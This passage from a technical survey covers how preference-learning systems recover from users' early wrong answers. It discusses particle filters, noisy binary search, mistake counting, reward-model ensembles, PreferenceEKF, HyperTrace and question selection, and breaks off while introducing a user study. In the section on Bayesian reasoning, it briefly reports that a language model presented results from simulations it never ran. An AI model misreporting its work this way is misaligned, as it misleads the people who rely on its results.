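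Chopin (2002) developed a particle filter for fixed quantities like this. *SMC2* summarizes it as sampling values, reweighting them after each new observation, and refreshing them by resampling followed by a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) move. The standard move is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. For each particle, the system proposes a nearby value and calculates the ratio of its probability, given all the answers, to that of the current value. It accepts the proposal if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. This version assumes that a proposal in one direction is as likely as one in the other. If the particles are a correct sample from the posterior, the rule leaves their distribution unchanged while separating the copies made by resampling.

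Suppose w can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand, and resampling has deleted every particle below 0.5. After the four answers in the table, the system proposes moving a particle from 0.5 to 0.4. The answers have a probability of 0.078 under w = 0.4 and 0.055 under w = 0.5, so the system accepts the move. It would accept the opposite move only 70% of the time. Particles therefore drift back towards the region below 0.43, where plan C is best. One small step may not be enough, so a system with no particles left in the right region needs several moves per particle or occasional large ones.

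The move step also works for hypotheses that aren't lists of weights. In *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), an expert's answers refine a set of causal graphs, diagrams showing which variables affect which others. A move adds, removes or reverses one arrow, or changes its strength, and the system rejects any graph with a loop.

To decide whether to accept a move, the system needs every answer so far, because it has not yet evaluated the new value of w against any of them. Ignatenko and colleagues' hearing-aid method can discard answers after each update, but a system that does so cannot recover this way.

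Another option is to draw new particles. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) fits a bell curve to the weighted particles after each answer and draws a new set from it to prevent collapse. In the example, the curve after the mistake would have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.19. About 11% of the new draws would fall where plan C is best, so the new set would still cover the right region without any stored answers. But a bell curve has only one peak. If the answers suggest that the user cares strongly about either cars or pedestrians, but not which, most new particles will land in the middle, which fits neither possibility.

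### Sampling the posterior afresh

A system can avoid resampling by drawing a new sample from the full posterior before each question. It starts from some value of w, applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule thousands of times, discards the early steps and keeps the values it visits afterwards. Because each new sample uses all the answers equally, an early error can make the region containing the true w unlikely for a while without permanently removing it.

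Canal and colleagues draw a fresh batch of samples in this way for each question. Their model uses logistic answers and a prior that is uniform over a box, so the posterior is log-concave and can't have separate peaks. A chain of small steps therefore can't get stuck on a false peak. But if the choice model includes a minimum error rate, such as the 5% chance of a slip at any gap in worth, the posterior can have several peaks, and the system should run chains from several starting points.

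The computing time depends on how long it takes to evaluate a hypothesis. With 20 answers and 10,000 steps, the system calculates 200,000 answer probabilities. For a weighted sum, a computer does this in a fraction of a second, but it would be far too slow if every new hypothesis required a simulation of a robot. For one user answering a few dozen questions about finished policies, fresh sampling seems the safer choice. A particle filter makes more sense when updates require a lot of computation or have to be almost instant.

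### What noisy binary search proves

The strongest guarantees about recovering from wrong answers come from noisy binary search. Ordinary binary search finds a target in an ordered list by repeatedly asking which half contains it and discarding the other. In the noisy version, each answer is independently wrong with probability p < 1/2. Finding a user's w is a noisy binary search if, for any value of w, the system can create a pair of plans that a user with that value would like equally. Her choice between them then shows which side of that value her own w is probably on.

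Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method in 1974 that keeps a weight on every part of the range and asks about a point close to the median of the weights. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes this method and its main result, that the probability of choosing the wrong part falls exponentially with the number of questions. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) reports that, for a continuous range, the expected distance from the target also falls exponentially when the system always asks at the median.

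Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, give a bound with explicit numbers. Their algorithm multiplies the weight of each position that fits the answer by 2(1 − p), and that of every other position by 2p. They show that the rescaled weights are exactly the Bayesian posterior. The algorithm stops when one position has a probability of at least 1 − δ. If all n positions are equally likely at the start, the expected number of questions is at most

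(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(p),

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits.

If the user answers wrongly 11% of the time, each answer gives half a bit of information. The system then needs at most 28 questions on average to find w among 100 values with 95% confidence, compared with seven if the user is never wrong. This bound rises to 74 questions at an error rate of 25% and about 480 at 40%. At 11%, halving the chance of a wrong result takes only two more questions.

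These figures assume that errors are equally likely on every question. Under the logistic model, errors are most common on close pairs, and a search uses closer and closer pairs as it narrows in on the user's w. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, allow for this. They consider a row of coins whose chances of landing heads increase along the row. The algorithm is given the order of the coins but not their chances, and has to find where the chances cross one half. In preference learning, each coin is a question, and the questions offer more and more comfort for one point of flow. The user is indifferent at the crossing.

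Their algorithms find a coin at or next to the crossing, to within a tolerance of ε in probability, at least three times out of four. The expected number of tosses is proportional to log n / ε², and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about four times as many answers. The constants in the proof are too large to use in designing a questionnaire. Even in the easy case of ε = 1/3, the main loop of the weighted algorithm takes 789 tosses for 100 coins.

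Karp and Kleinberg also give an algorithm that recovers from wrong answers without weights. It keeps one interval at a time, as ordinary binary search does, but tests both ends of the interval again before narrowing it. If both tests of an end suggest that the crossing lies outside, it returns to the previous, larger interval. So an algorithm can recover without keeping many hypotheses if it can undo a step and uses some questions for checking.

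With several objectives, the hypotheses no longer form a line. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, treats each hypothesis as a complete list of answers to every possible question, and chooses the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly. If the user makes mistakes, the simple fix is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. Nowak instead multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a constant, which is larger if the hypothesis matches the user's answer and smaller if it doesn't. This method identifies the right one of N hypotheses, with high confidence, after a number of questions proportional to log N. His bound on the number of questions needed with majority votes is larger by a further logarithmic factor.

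For a single user, that difference can be small. In the search over 100 values, asking seven questions up to seven times each and taking the majority answer would also reach 95% confidence at an error rate of 11%. If the system stops repeating a question once four answers agree, it needs about 31 answers on average, compared with the bound of 28 for weighted search.

Nowak's result requires the true hypothesis to be in the set and some of the available questions to divide the hypotheses fairly evenly. All these proofs also require errors to be independent, even when the system repeats a question, so they don't cover a user who misreads the columns the same way every time.

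### Counting mistakes instead of updating probabilities

In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) keep many hypotheses without giving them probabilities. Each hypothesis is a set of weights for the objectives. Their system draws a few thousand sets at random and keeps the same sample for the whole session. For each set, it counts how many of the user's answers would have been mistakes if those weights were correct. It treats a set as plausible if its count is within κ of the lowest count (κ is 2 in the experiments), and stops when all the plausible sets agree on the best option.

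Because the cut-off is relative to the best hypothesis, some hypothesis always survives, and one that drops out can return if the others make more mistakes. The designer doesn't have to specify the error rate. Suppose it is 10%, and a wrong hypothesis disagrees with the true one on 10 of the questions so far. On average, the wrong hypothesis will have 8 more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so it will rarely be within 2 mistakes of the best.

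The method is closer to Bayes' rule than its description as non-Bayesian suggests. Under the constant-flip model with equal priors, the log-odds between two hypotheses equal the difference in their mistake counts times log((1 − ε)/ε). At an error rate of 10%, setting κ = 2 keeps every hypothesis at least 1/81 as probable as the best one.

Counting mistakes loses information if the user's errors depend on the gap in worth between the options. After the four answers in the signal-plan example, w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 have one mistake each and w = 0.8 has three, so all three are still plausible. Plans A and C tie under w = 0.5, so the system never counts an answer about them as a mistake against w = 0.5. More right answers about A and C would therefore never put w = 0.2 ahead of w = 0.5, and another wrong answer would count against w = 0.2 alone. Under the logistic model, however, comparing A and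 C is the best question for telling w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 apart.

Escamocher and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who chose among 1,000 options and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. They tried two ways of picking questions. The quick version compares the two options that are best for the most plausible hypotheses, and the even-split version searches for the pair that divides those hypotheses most equally. They compared both versions with a Bayesian method that uses 50,000 particles and a regret-based method that rules out all weights that contradict an answer. The table gives averages over 100 users, with time in seconds per question.

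| Method | Questions, 3 objectives | Time | Correct choice | Questions, 6 objectives | Time | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake count, quick | 10.7 | 0.04 | 100% | 35.9 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Mistake count, even split | 11.6 | 0.29 | 100% | 28.4 | 4.79 | 100% |
| Bayesian, 50,000 particles | 12.1 | 2.62 | 97% | 35.9 | 5.50 | 100% |
| Regret-based | 4.6 | 4.12 | 60% | 16.7 | 3.69 | 28% |

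The regret-based method asks the fewest questions because it reaches high confidence too soon, and it is usually wrong when there are six objectives. The other three methods are about equally accurate, since a difference of 3 percentage points represents only three users.

The quick version is about 70 to 145 times faster than the Bayesian method, but counting mistakes instead of updating weights probably explains little of the difference. With five objectives, the quick and even-split versions both took about 0.036 seconds to update their mistake counts, but the quick version chose a question in 0.0003 seconds and the even-split version took 2.5 seconds. Multiplying 4,000 weights by a likelihood should take about as long as updating 4,000 counts, so a Bayesian system with an equally simple way of choosing questions could be nearly as fast. The quick version also needs about 16 seconds of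 preparation for each new set of options, which can be done before any user arrives.

Accuracy fell when users made more mistakes. With four objectives and 10,000 hypotheses, the system chose correctly for all 100 users at error rates up to 15%, but for 94 at 20% and 88 at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues recommend a larger κ for noisier users, which means asking them more questions.

They also prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as κ grows. The proof assumes that errors are independent and occur at a rate below one half, and that at least one hypothesis in the sample matches the user's true preferences on every question. With 4,000 hypotheses and an error rate of 10%, the bound in the proof falls below 5% only when κ reaches 39. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee at κ = 2, the setting they tested, and only the simulations support it. Every simulated user's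 preferences were exactly a weighted sum. With six objectives, these users answered 28 to 36 questions, more than either of Amsterdam's traffic experts answered with 11 objectives.

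## Several hypotheses in neural reward models and language models

For the signal plans, a hypothesis is a single number, and the system can easily list a thousand of them and weight each one. A robot's reward is often a neural network, so one hypothesis is a setting of all the network's thousands or millions of parameters. Nearly all random settings are useless, so the system has to train each hypothesis before weighting it. In a chatbot, a hypothesis may be a sentence such as "she likes short answers with an example". A language model can write many of these, but no formula gives the probability that such a user would pick one reply over another.

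### Ensembles of networks

Designers of neural reward models often get several hypotheses by training an ensemble, a small group of networks that all learn from the same answers. The networks, often five, start from different random parameters and are trained on the answers in different orders, so they finish with different parameters. The system averages their predictions and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in 2017 in early work on learning rewards from human comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) credits ensembles and the related method of dropout with making it practical for neural reward models to select their own questions.

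An ensemble, unlike a particle filter, keeps its members equally weighted after an answer, and training moves every member towards that answer. Suppose three members start at w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the system trains each on the mistaken answer "A over C" with the earlier penalty, λ = 10. Because the penalised fit has only one peak, all three finish at w = 0.61 and recommend plan A. Bayes' rule would have left a probability of 0.41 on the two hypotheses that don't favor A.

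Neural networks don't converge this neatly, because many parameter settings fit a few answers equally well. The members will still differ about policies unlike any the user has compared, but they have all learned the same mistake about plans A and C and plans that resemble them. Their disagreement shows where the user has given little information, but it can miss errors in her answers.

One remedy is the bootstrap, in which each member trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. If one of four answers is wrong, each member has a 32% chance of training without the wrong answer, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of five members will. The bootstrap has no effect after a single answer, because every sample contains that answer. A designer can also penalise each member for moving away from its own starting point instead of from 0.5. The three members then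 finish at 0.42, 0.61 and 0.83, and the first still recommends plan C. Zhou and Biyik trained every member of their ensemble on all the answers and did not measure how often the members made the same mistake.

### A bell curve over part of the network

Training five networks takes about five times as long as training one, so researchers have looked for faster ways to sample plausible networks. Dropout trains a single network while randomly switching off some of its parameters. The system keeps doing this when it makes predictions and treats each random pattern as a separate hypothesis. Zhou and Biyik cite findings that this approximates the posterior poorly. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around one trained network, as it does for a Gaussian process. Last-layer sampling trains the whole network normally, then runs Markov chain Monte Carlo on the final layer only.

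Zhou and Biyik propose a different method, PreferenceEKF, which relies on evidence that the useful settings of a large network lie close to a much smaller space. It first trains the network on eight labelled comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which the snapshots varied most. The method then describes the whole network with 200 numbers, z:

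all parameters = A × z + the parameters at the end of that training,

where A is a fixed matrix containing the 200 directions. The posterior is a bell curve over z. To get another hypothesis, the system draws a z and converts it into a complete network, which takes far less time than training one.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the bell curve. This is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. It approximates the S-shaped choice model by a straight line near the current estimate, and moves the mean as follows:

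new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability),

where the answer is 1 or 0. The gain K is larger when the system is unsure about the parameters and smaller when the designer assumes noisier answers.

With one weight, we can work through this by hand. Suppose w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the predicted probability of "A over C" is 0.5. Under the logistic model, the answer then has a variance of 0.25. With the noise variance set to 0.25, the wrong answer moves the mean to 0.61, the same as the penalised fit with λ = 10. Zhou and Biyik set the noise variance to 0.07 for every comparison, which would move the mean to 0.70 in this example. That setting suits answers that are wrong about 8% of the time, but it is too low when the system can't predict the answer, as often happens early in a session.

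Zhou and Biyik found that the method was sensitive to its noise settings. With a wide prior and a low noise variance, predictions improved for a few answers and then got steadily worse. With a narrow prior and a high noise variance, the network barely learned. The filter also uses each answer only once, like the hearing-aid method, and its bell curve has only one peak.

### How well the subspace method predicts answers

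The main experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for offline control, where a system learns from existing data without acting. The tasks included simulated running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. After eight comparisons for initial training, simulated users answered 60 more comparisons of short clips, and about 5–15% of their answers were wrong. Zhou and Biyik measured the probability each method gave to the answers in 3,000 new comparisons. PreferenceEKF did significantly better over the session than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. It did about as well as last-layer sampling, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours.

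The ensemble had only five networks in this comparison, while the other methods drew 100 samples each. Zhou and Biyik therefore repeated the experiment with five for every method, and PreferenceEKF still did best. A separate test varied the number of networks, with three runs per setting. The table shows the average log-likelihood of new answers at the end of the session. Values closer to zero are better, and giving both possible answers equal probability would score −0.693.

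| Networks trained or sampled | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.220 | −0.518 | −0.774 |
| 30 | −0.267 | −0.462 | −0.704 |
| 100 | −0.255 | −0.308 | −0.721 |

Extra samples did not improve PreferenceEKF, so its advantage seems to come from the distribution it samples from. An ensemble of 100 networks came fairly close to its performance, but few designers would train that many for one user.

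The runs without an initial dataset are especially relevant to early errors. In the standard version, the first eight answers determine the directions in which the network can change, and later answers can't add any, so early errors might limit the network for the rest of the session. Without initial data, the method chooses the directions at random, so the user's answers can't affect them. This version still outperformed the other methods on average across all 12 tasks. In a smaller test on one walking task, random directions worked less well than trained ones when there were few of them, but matched or beat them as the number grew. Random directions therefore look like the safer choice for a system that expects unreliable first answers.

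The evidence from human answers is much less favorable. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted new answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent. That is plausible, but the workers' mistakes could also be a cause. The simulated users followed the logistic model exactly, and real people may not. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with one real person.

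Policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well, even though some methods predicted the answers better. The networks in the main experiments were small, with two layers of 64 units. Speed tests used networks of up to about two million parameters, but Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

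### Hypotheses written as sentences

When there is no formula for scoring sentences, a language model can judge how well each reply suits a given kind of user. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to infer what someone is thinking. A language model writes several hypotheses about the person's mental state, revises them at each step, and estimates how likely the person's next action would be under each. These estimates update each hypothesis's weight, as in a particle filter.

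Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, apply a related method to a chatbot user who picks her favourite from several replies at each turn. Their system keeps five weighted hypotheses, such as a preference for concise details or for more cautious wording. At each turn it works as follows:

1. A gate decides whether the turn contains evidence about the user's preferences. The system puts this question to a language model five times and skips the turn if the majority says no, as it might for a greeting or a typing error.
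2. The language model writes five hypotheses at the first useful turn, and revises or replaces each of them at later ones.
3. For each hypothesis, the language model scores every reply by how much a user of that kind would like it.
4. The logistic choice model turns the scores into the probability of the user's actual choice, and the system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by this probability.
5. If the weights become too uneven, the system resamples the hypotheses.
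6. It merges hypotheses that are nearly the same, then fills the empty places with hypotheses about aspects of preference that the others don't cover.

Suppose the user picks the shorter of two replies. Under the hypothesis "she wants short answers", the language model scores the short reply 4 and the long one 2, so her choice has a probability of 0.88. Under "she wants worked examples", it scores them 2 and 3, so the probability is 0.27. If these were the only hypotheses and started with equal weights, the weights would become 0.77 and 0.23.

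The reliability β is fixed at 1 in this calculation, so the strength of the update depends on the scale of the scores. If the language model had given scores twice as large, the first weight would have been 0.89. Shen and colleagues checked that repeated scoring gave similar results, but they note that this doesn't show the scores are calibrated.

The last step protects against collapse better than copying would, because a new sentence can cover a possibility missing from all five hypotheses. The second step is riskier because the system revises its hypotheses after seeing the user's choice, then weights them by how well they explain the same choice, so the choice counts twice. If an early choice was a mistake, the language model may rewrite all five hypotheses to fit it. The weights can't correct this, because they only compare the five with one another.

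At the end of a session, the system blends the current weights into a long-term memory, which supplies hypotheses for later sessions. The new weights get a share of

α = (1 − e^(−n)) × √(1 − H),

where n is the number of turns that passed the gate and H measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when they are equal. Applied to the three signal-plan hypotheses, this gives a share of 0.29 after the single wrong answer and 0.53 after the four answers that led to plan C. The formula therefore discounts short sessions, but one mistaken choice can still have a noticeable effect on memory.

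### What the HyperTrace experiments isolate

Shen and colleagues tested the system on data from 50 real users in the PRISM dataset and 50 simulated users in PersonaMem-v2. The system used what it had inferred to predict which reply the user would choose next. After turn 20, it was right 61.4% of the time on PRISM, compared with 54.4% for a method that keeps a single running summary of the user. On PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%.

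The next table shows how the system performed on PRISM with one part removed at a time. It also includes the running summary and HyperAlign, an earlier method that extracts five hypotheses from the whole history for each prediction.

| Version | Correct predictions after turn 20 |
|---|---|
| HyperTrace, complete | 61.4% |
| Without topic labels | 55.7% |
| Five hypotheses, no long-term memory | 54.9% |
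| Without gradual blending into memory | 54.6% |
| Single running summary | 54.4% |
| Without the gate | 50.5% |
| HyperAlign | 49.6% |

The gate made the largest difference. It skipped 49% of the turns on PRISM, and without it the system did worse than the running summary. This fits the idea that trying to explain choices that have little to do with a user's lasting preferences can mislead a system. The gate filters turns by whether they are informative, not by whether the choice agrees with the current hypotheses, so it shouldn't discard answers for being surprising, as some filters do. But it can't detect a mistake on an informative turn.

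None of these versions keeps only one hypothesis while leaving the rest of the system unchanged, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from having several. The version without long-term memory still has five weighted hypotheses, but it beat the single summary by only half a percentage point. HyperAlign also produces several hypotheses and did worse than the summary. Several hypotheses don't seem to be enough by themselves, although they may help in combination with the gate and the memory.

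A smaller experiment tested whether the hypotheses need to differ from one another. When the system replaced near-duplicates with paraphrases instead of new ideas, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.0%. This suggests that varied ideas help, but the comparison covered only 28 users and used a cheaper configuration than the main experiment. Using five different language models to revise the hypotheses didn't help either, with accuracy at 56.2%. Different models may produce similar hypotheses. When a second language model wrote opening hypotheses for the same users, about four of the five matched the first model's.

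Since these averages start after turn 20, they don't show how well the system performs during a user's first few choices. In the early turns, methods that simply gave the language model examples of the user's past choices produced replies closer to the ones she picked. The results were more encouraging in a test that withheld 80% of the choices. The cheaper configuration's accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 55.7%, while the running summary's fell from 54.4% to 45.8%.

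### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

HyperTrace gets scores from the language model and does the weighting itself. A simpler system would give the language model all the user's answers and have it infer what she probably wants. This works only if the model adjusts its estimate by roughly the right amount after each answer.

Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without special training tend to fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of working out what the particular user wants. *BASIL* (2025) cites a finding that language models' belief updates stray further from Bayes' rule than people's do. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the rule.

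Bayesian teaching can also help, by training a language model on examples of the predictions that an ideal Bayesian system would make. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) concludes that models can learn this kind of reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

More recent results suggest that reasoning at length can close much of the gap without special training. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models could identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions and, given the prior and the likelihood formulas, identify an invented protein from experimental results. Models that answered immediately ended up assigning the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian system did. With reasoning switched on, the models' updates were almost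 exact for the simpler proteins, and the best model was mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

The harder proteins had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it matched the exact system.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need systems that do the weighting outside the language model. This seems premature for preference learning. The protein task came with the correct probability of every result, but a designer doesn't have these probabilities when a user makes mistakes. Even a language model that reasons perfectly will put too much or too little weight on a user's first answer if it starts from a poor guess about her reliability.

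Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities often contradict one another when it gives them in separate conversations. For example, it might give one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5. This happened in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule tested. Within one conversation, it happened in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for a smaller open model. HyperTrace scores its hypotheses separately, so the scores for one may be on a wider scale than those for another, which would affect the weights. Scoring all the hypotheses together might reduce this, but Shen and colleagues don't report trying it.

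### Priors from other users

A system that has served other people can use their preferences to set the starting probabilities for each new user. Suppose 70% of earlier users at the junction had w = 0.2, 20% had w = 0.5 and 10% had w = 0.8. With these shares as the prior, the wrong answer "A over C" leaves the true hypothesis with a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.07 under equal priors. The system installs plan B, and the user loses 1.6 instead of 4.2. If she then picks C over A, the system switches to plan C after two answers instead of four.

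The same prior hurts users with unusual tastes. A user with w = 0.8 who correctly picks A over C gets plan B and loses 1.6 until she confirms her answer, whereas equal priors would have given her plan A immediately. Hierarchical Bayes had the same strength and weakness in the wine survey.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a system that learns such a prior as it goes. The setting is a chatbot tutor with six teaching styles. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each. After every session, the system fits a mixture of bell curves to the preferences of all the students so far, and the next student starts from this mixture. The mixture always includes a broad bell curve to cover students unlike any seen before, with a weight of at least 20 / (20 + n) after n students. This minimum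 is 50% after 20 students and about 6% after 300.

As a second safeguard, the system uses the learned prior only after at least eight students have finished, and only while the prior has predicted earlier students' choices better than a method that treats each student separately.

Puech and colleagues measured how much worse the displayed answers were than the best ones available, excluding the loss that is unavoidable when a system shows two different styles. Across three groups of 350 new students, this loss was 23–26% lower than when the system learned about each student separately. The reduction was 14–16% for the first quarter of students and 27–31% for the last. These figures cover whole sessions, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the first few answers. A language model simulated the students. On 204 comparisons, its choices matched two of the researchers' choices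 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

The shape of the prior mattered less than its width. On the students used to develop the system, a single bell curve with a suitable spread did as well as the mixture. Using a single narrow type instead raised the loss by 16% for those students and by 9–30% in the three test groups. Two other methods that learn the average preference of earlier users did worse in one group than learning about each student separately. A prior from other users has to include how much people differ, or the system will assign too much probability to the next person being typical.

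In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the learned prior increased the loss by 13% without the second safeguard. With the safeguard, the loss was about the same as when the system learned about each user separately.

A neural reward model can also get a prior from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a network on comparisons from ten robot tasks to find starting parameters that would adapt to a new task in a few training steps. On six new tasks, it generally matched an earlier method while using a twentieth as many comparisons. That can still be a lot for one person to answer, since the earlier method needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

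Each time new answers arrived, Hejna and Sadigh reset the network to these starting parameters and trained it again on all the answers for the new task. A version that continued from its latest state did worse. This suggests that retraining from a good starting point works better than continuing from parameters fitted to the early answers, although the two versions also used different training procedures. The simulated answers in this comparison came directly from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reset helps a network recover from a user's mistakes.

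## Choosing the next comparison and deciding when to stop

After the mistaken answer "A over C", the system's three hypotheses, w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, have probabilities of 0.07, 0.33 and 0.59. It can now ask the user to compare A and C again, A and B, or B and C. A question is useful only if the hypotheses give different probabilities for its answer, because either answer will then make some of them less likely.

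Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a system with no control over the pairs can learn to predict the user's answers to more pairs of the same kind. But for many sources of pairs, it can't recover her weights without strong assumptions, even if she never makes a mistake. A system that picks its own pairs can recover them efficiently, with or without noise. Suppose every pair of signal plans trades one point of flow for one point of comfort. An error-free user's answers then depend only on whether w is above or below 0.5. The system could predict all of them and still be unable to distinguish a w of 0.2, which makes C the best plan, from a w of 0.45, which makes B the best.

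### Three ways to pick a question

Under Bayes' rule, the total weight of the hypotheses shrinks after each answer, before the system rescales it to 1. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage:

volume removal = sum over the possible answers of P(answer) × (1 − P(answer)),

where P(answer) is the system's prediction, averaged over its hypotheses. The score is highest when the system expects each answer half the time.

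Information gain subtracts the part of that uncertainty which comes from noise:

information gain = H(answer) − the average over hypotheses of H(answer given the hypothesis).

H is the entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the user will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her preference function. The difference equals the expected fall in the entropy of the hypotheses themselves, because, as Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, explain, an answer carries as much information about the preference as the preference does about the answer. With M equally weighted samples of w, the system can calculate the gain as

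(1/M) × the sum, over answers and samples, of P(answer | w) × log₂ [P(answer | w) / P(answer)].

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, uses random draws instead of a score. The system draws a hypothesis with a probability equal to its weight and finds the best policy under it. It then repeats this with a second draw and asks the user to compare the two policies. If both draws lead to the same policy, it draws again. The chance of asking about policies i and j is therefore proportional to

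P(i is the best policy) × P(j is the best policy).

The table shows all three methods applied after the mistaken answer, with β = 0.5. The last row is a pointless question about two identical plans.

| Question | Chance of the first option | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Chance under posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 16% |
| A or B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 75% |
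| B or C | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 9% |
| A or a copy of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

Volume removal gives its highest score to a comparison between two identical plans, which teaches the system nothing. Whatever the user answers, every hypothesis loses half its weight, and rescaling restores it. The same problem arises when the plans differ but the user can hardly tell them apart. It gets worse when the system can generate new policies, because it can then always find a pair of near-copies. Information gain avoids this problem by taking the system's overall uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the average uncertainty under each hypothesis. When every hypothesis makes both answers equally likely, the two terms cancel. Information gain therefore favors questions that the user could answer easily if she knew her own preferences, but whose answers the system can't yet predict. Bıyık covers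 both methods for robots, and he and his colleagues argued for information gain in 2019 partly for these reasons.

The two scores differ only if noise varies from question to question. In the constant-flip model the user errs equally often on every pair, so the second term is the same for all questions (leaving aside exact ties), and both scores are highest for the most even split. The scores also nearly match if the designer sets β far too high, because the second term is then close to zero. A system using information gain will then also pick close pairs, because its model overestimates how reliably the user can answer them.

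Posterior sampling mostly shows policies that are likely to be good, which helps if the user has to try each one, as with an exoskeleton. After an early wrong answer, however, it mostly shows policies that fit that answer. Plan C appears in only a quarter of the questions at first, so the user might answer several before she sees it again. But its chance of appearing stays above zero as long as w = 0.2 has some probability.

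All three methods look only one question ahead. Pallone and colleagues prove that this is enough for reducing entropy if the noise depends only on which option the user truly prefers and the system can construct any options it needs. The logistic model breaks the first condition because its noise depends on the gap in worth. Pallone and colleagues also tested the knowledge gradient, which picks the question that should most improve predictions of the user's answers to random comparisons. It performed about as well as information gain in simulation but takes far more computation. The computation it needs to search 15 options would be enough to search 149 with information gain.

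### Two options or three

Using information gain to choose the number of options as well tends to produce questions with more options, since more possible answers can carry more information. Suppose a user picks her true favorite 70% of the time, whether she sees two options or three, and spreads her mistakes evenly. The best pairwise question then yields 0.12 bits and the best three-way question 0.40. But three options may be harder to compare than two, and if her accuracy falls to 53% with three, the advantage disappears.

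Pallone and colleagues simulated users choosing among 13,108 physics papers, with two or three papers per question. Entropy always fell faster with three. But three-way questions led to fewer errors in predicting a user's choice between two random papers only if noise was low and the system knew little about the user beforehand. With high noise, the system learned nothing about the user from three-way questions but still learned from pairwise ones. They conclude that information gain should not decide the number of options.

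This seems to conflict with the simulations by Zintgraf and colleagues, in which rankings beat pairs most clearly when noise was high. But those users could correct their whole list at every question, while users in the physics study made one choice from a new set each time. A ranking also gives more information than a single choice from three. The final test in the physics study used pairs, which may have favored learning from pairs. Neither simulation shows how much less accurate a real person becomes with a third option. Pairs seem safer for the first few questions, when answers are most likely to be noisy. A ranking that the user can revisit and correct may be worth the extra effort later.

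### Two recent tests with people

A system can score every possible pair of three signal plans, but a robot can move in endless ways, so the system first needs a manageable set of candidates. *CRED* combines posterior sampling with information gain. It draws many weightings from the posterior, keeps a few that differ strongly from one another, and computes the best behavior for each. It then asks the user to compare the pair of behaviors with the highest information gain.

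Keeping diverse weightings helps after an early error. The hypothesis w = 0.2 has a probability of only 0.07, but there is a 98% chance that it comes up at least once in 50 draws. A system that favors variety would then keep it and include plan C among its candidates.

CRED also changes the setting of the question. For a robot that carries coffee across a table, it searches for an arrangement of objects for which the competing weightings would produce visibly different paths. For a delivery robot, it changes the street surfaces. The worry that impossible options raise false hopes applies in full to a single junction with a fixed layout, but is weaker for a robot that will work on many tables.

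In the user study, 25 participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods, two of which were baselines. One baseline picked the most informative pair from random movements in random settings. The other built its questions around the average of the system's current beliefs, with some random variation. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one, and participants' ratings of how easy it was to choose.

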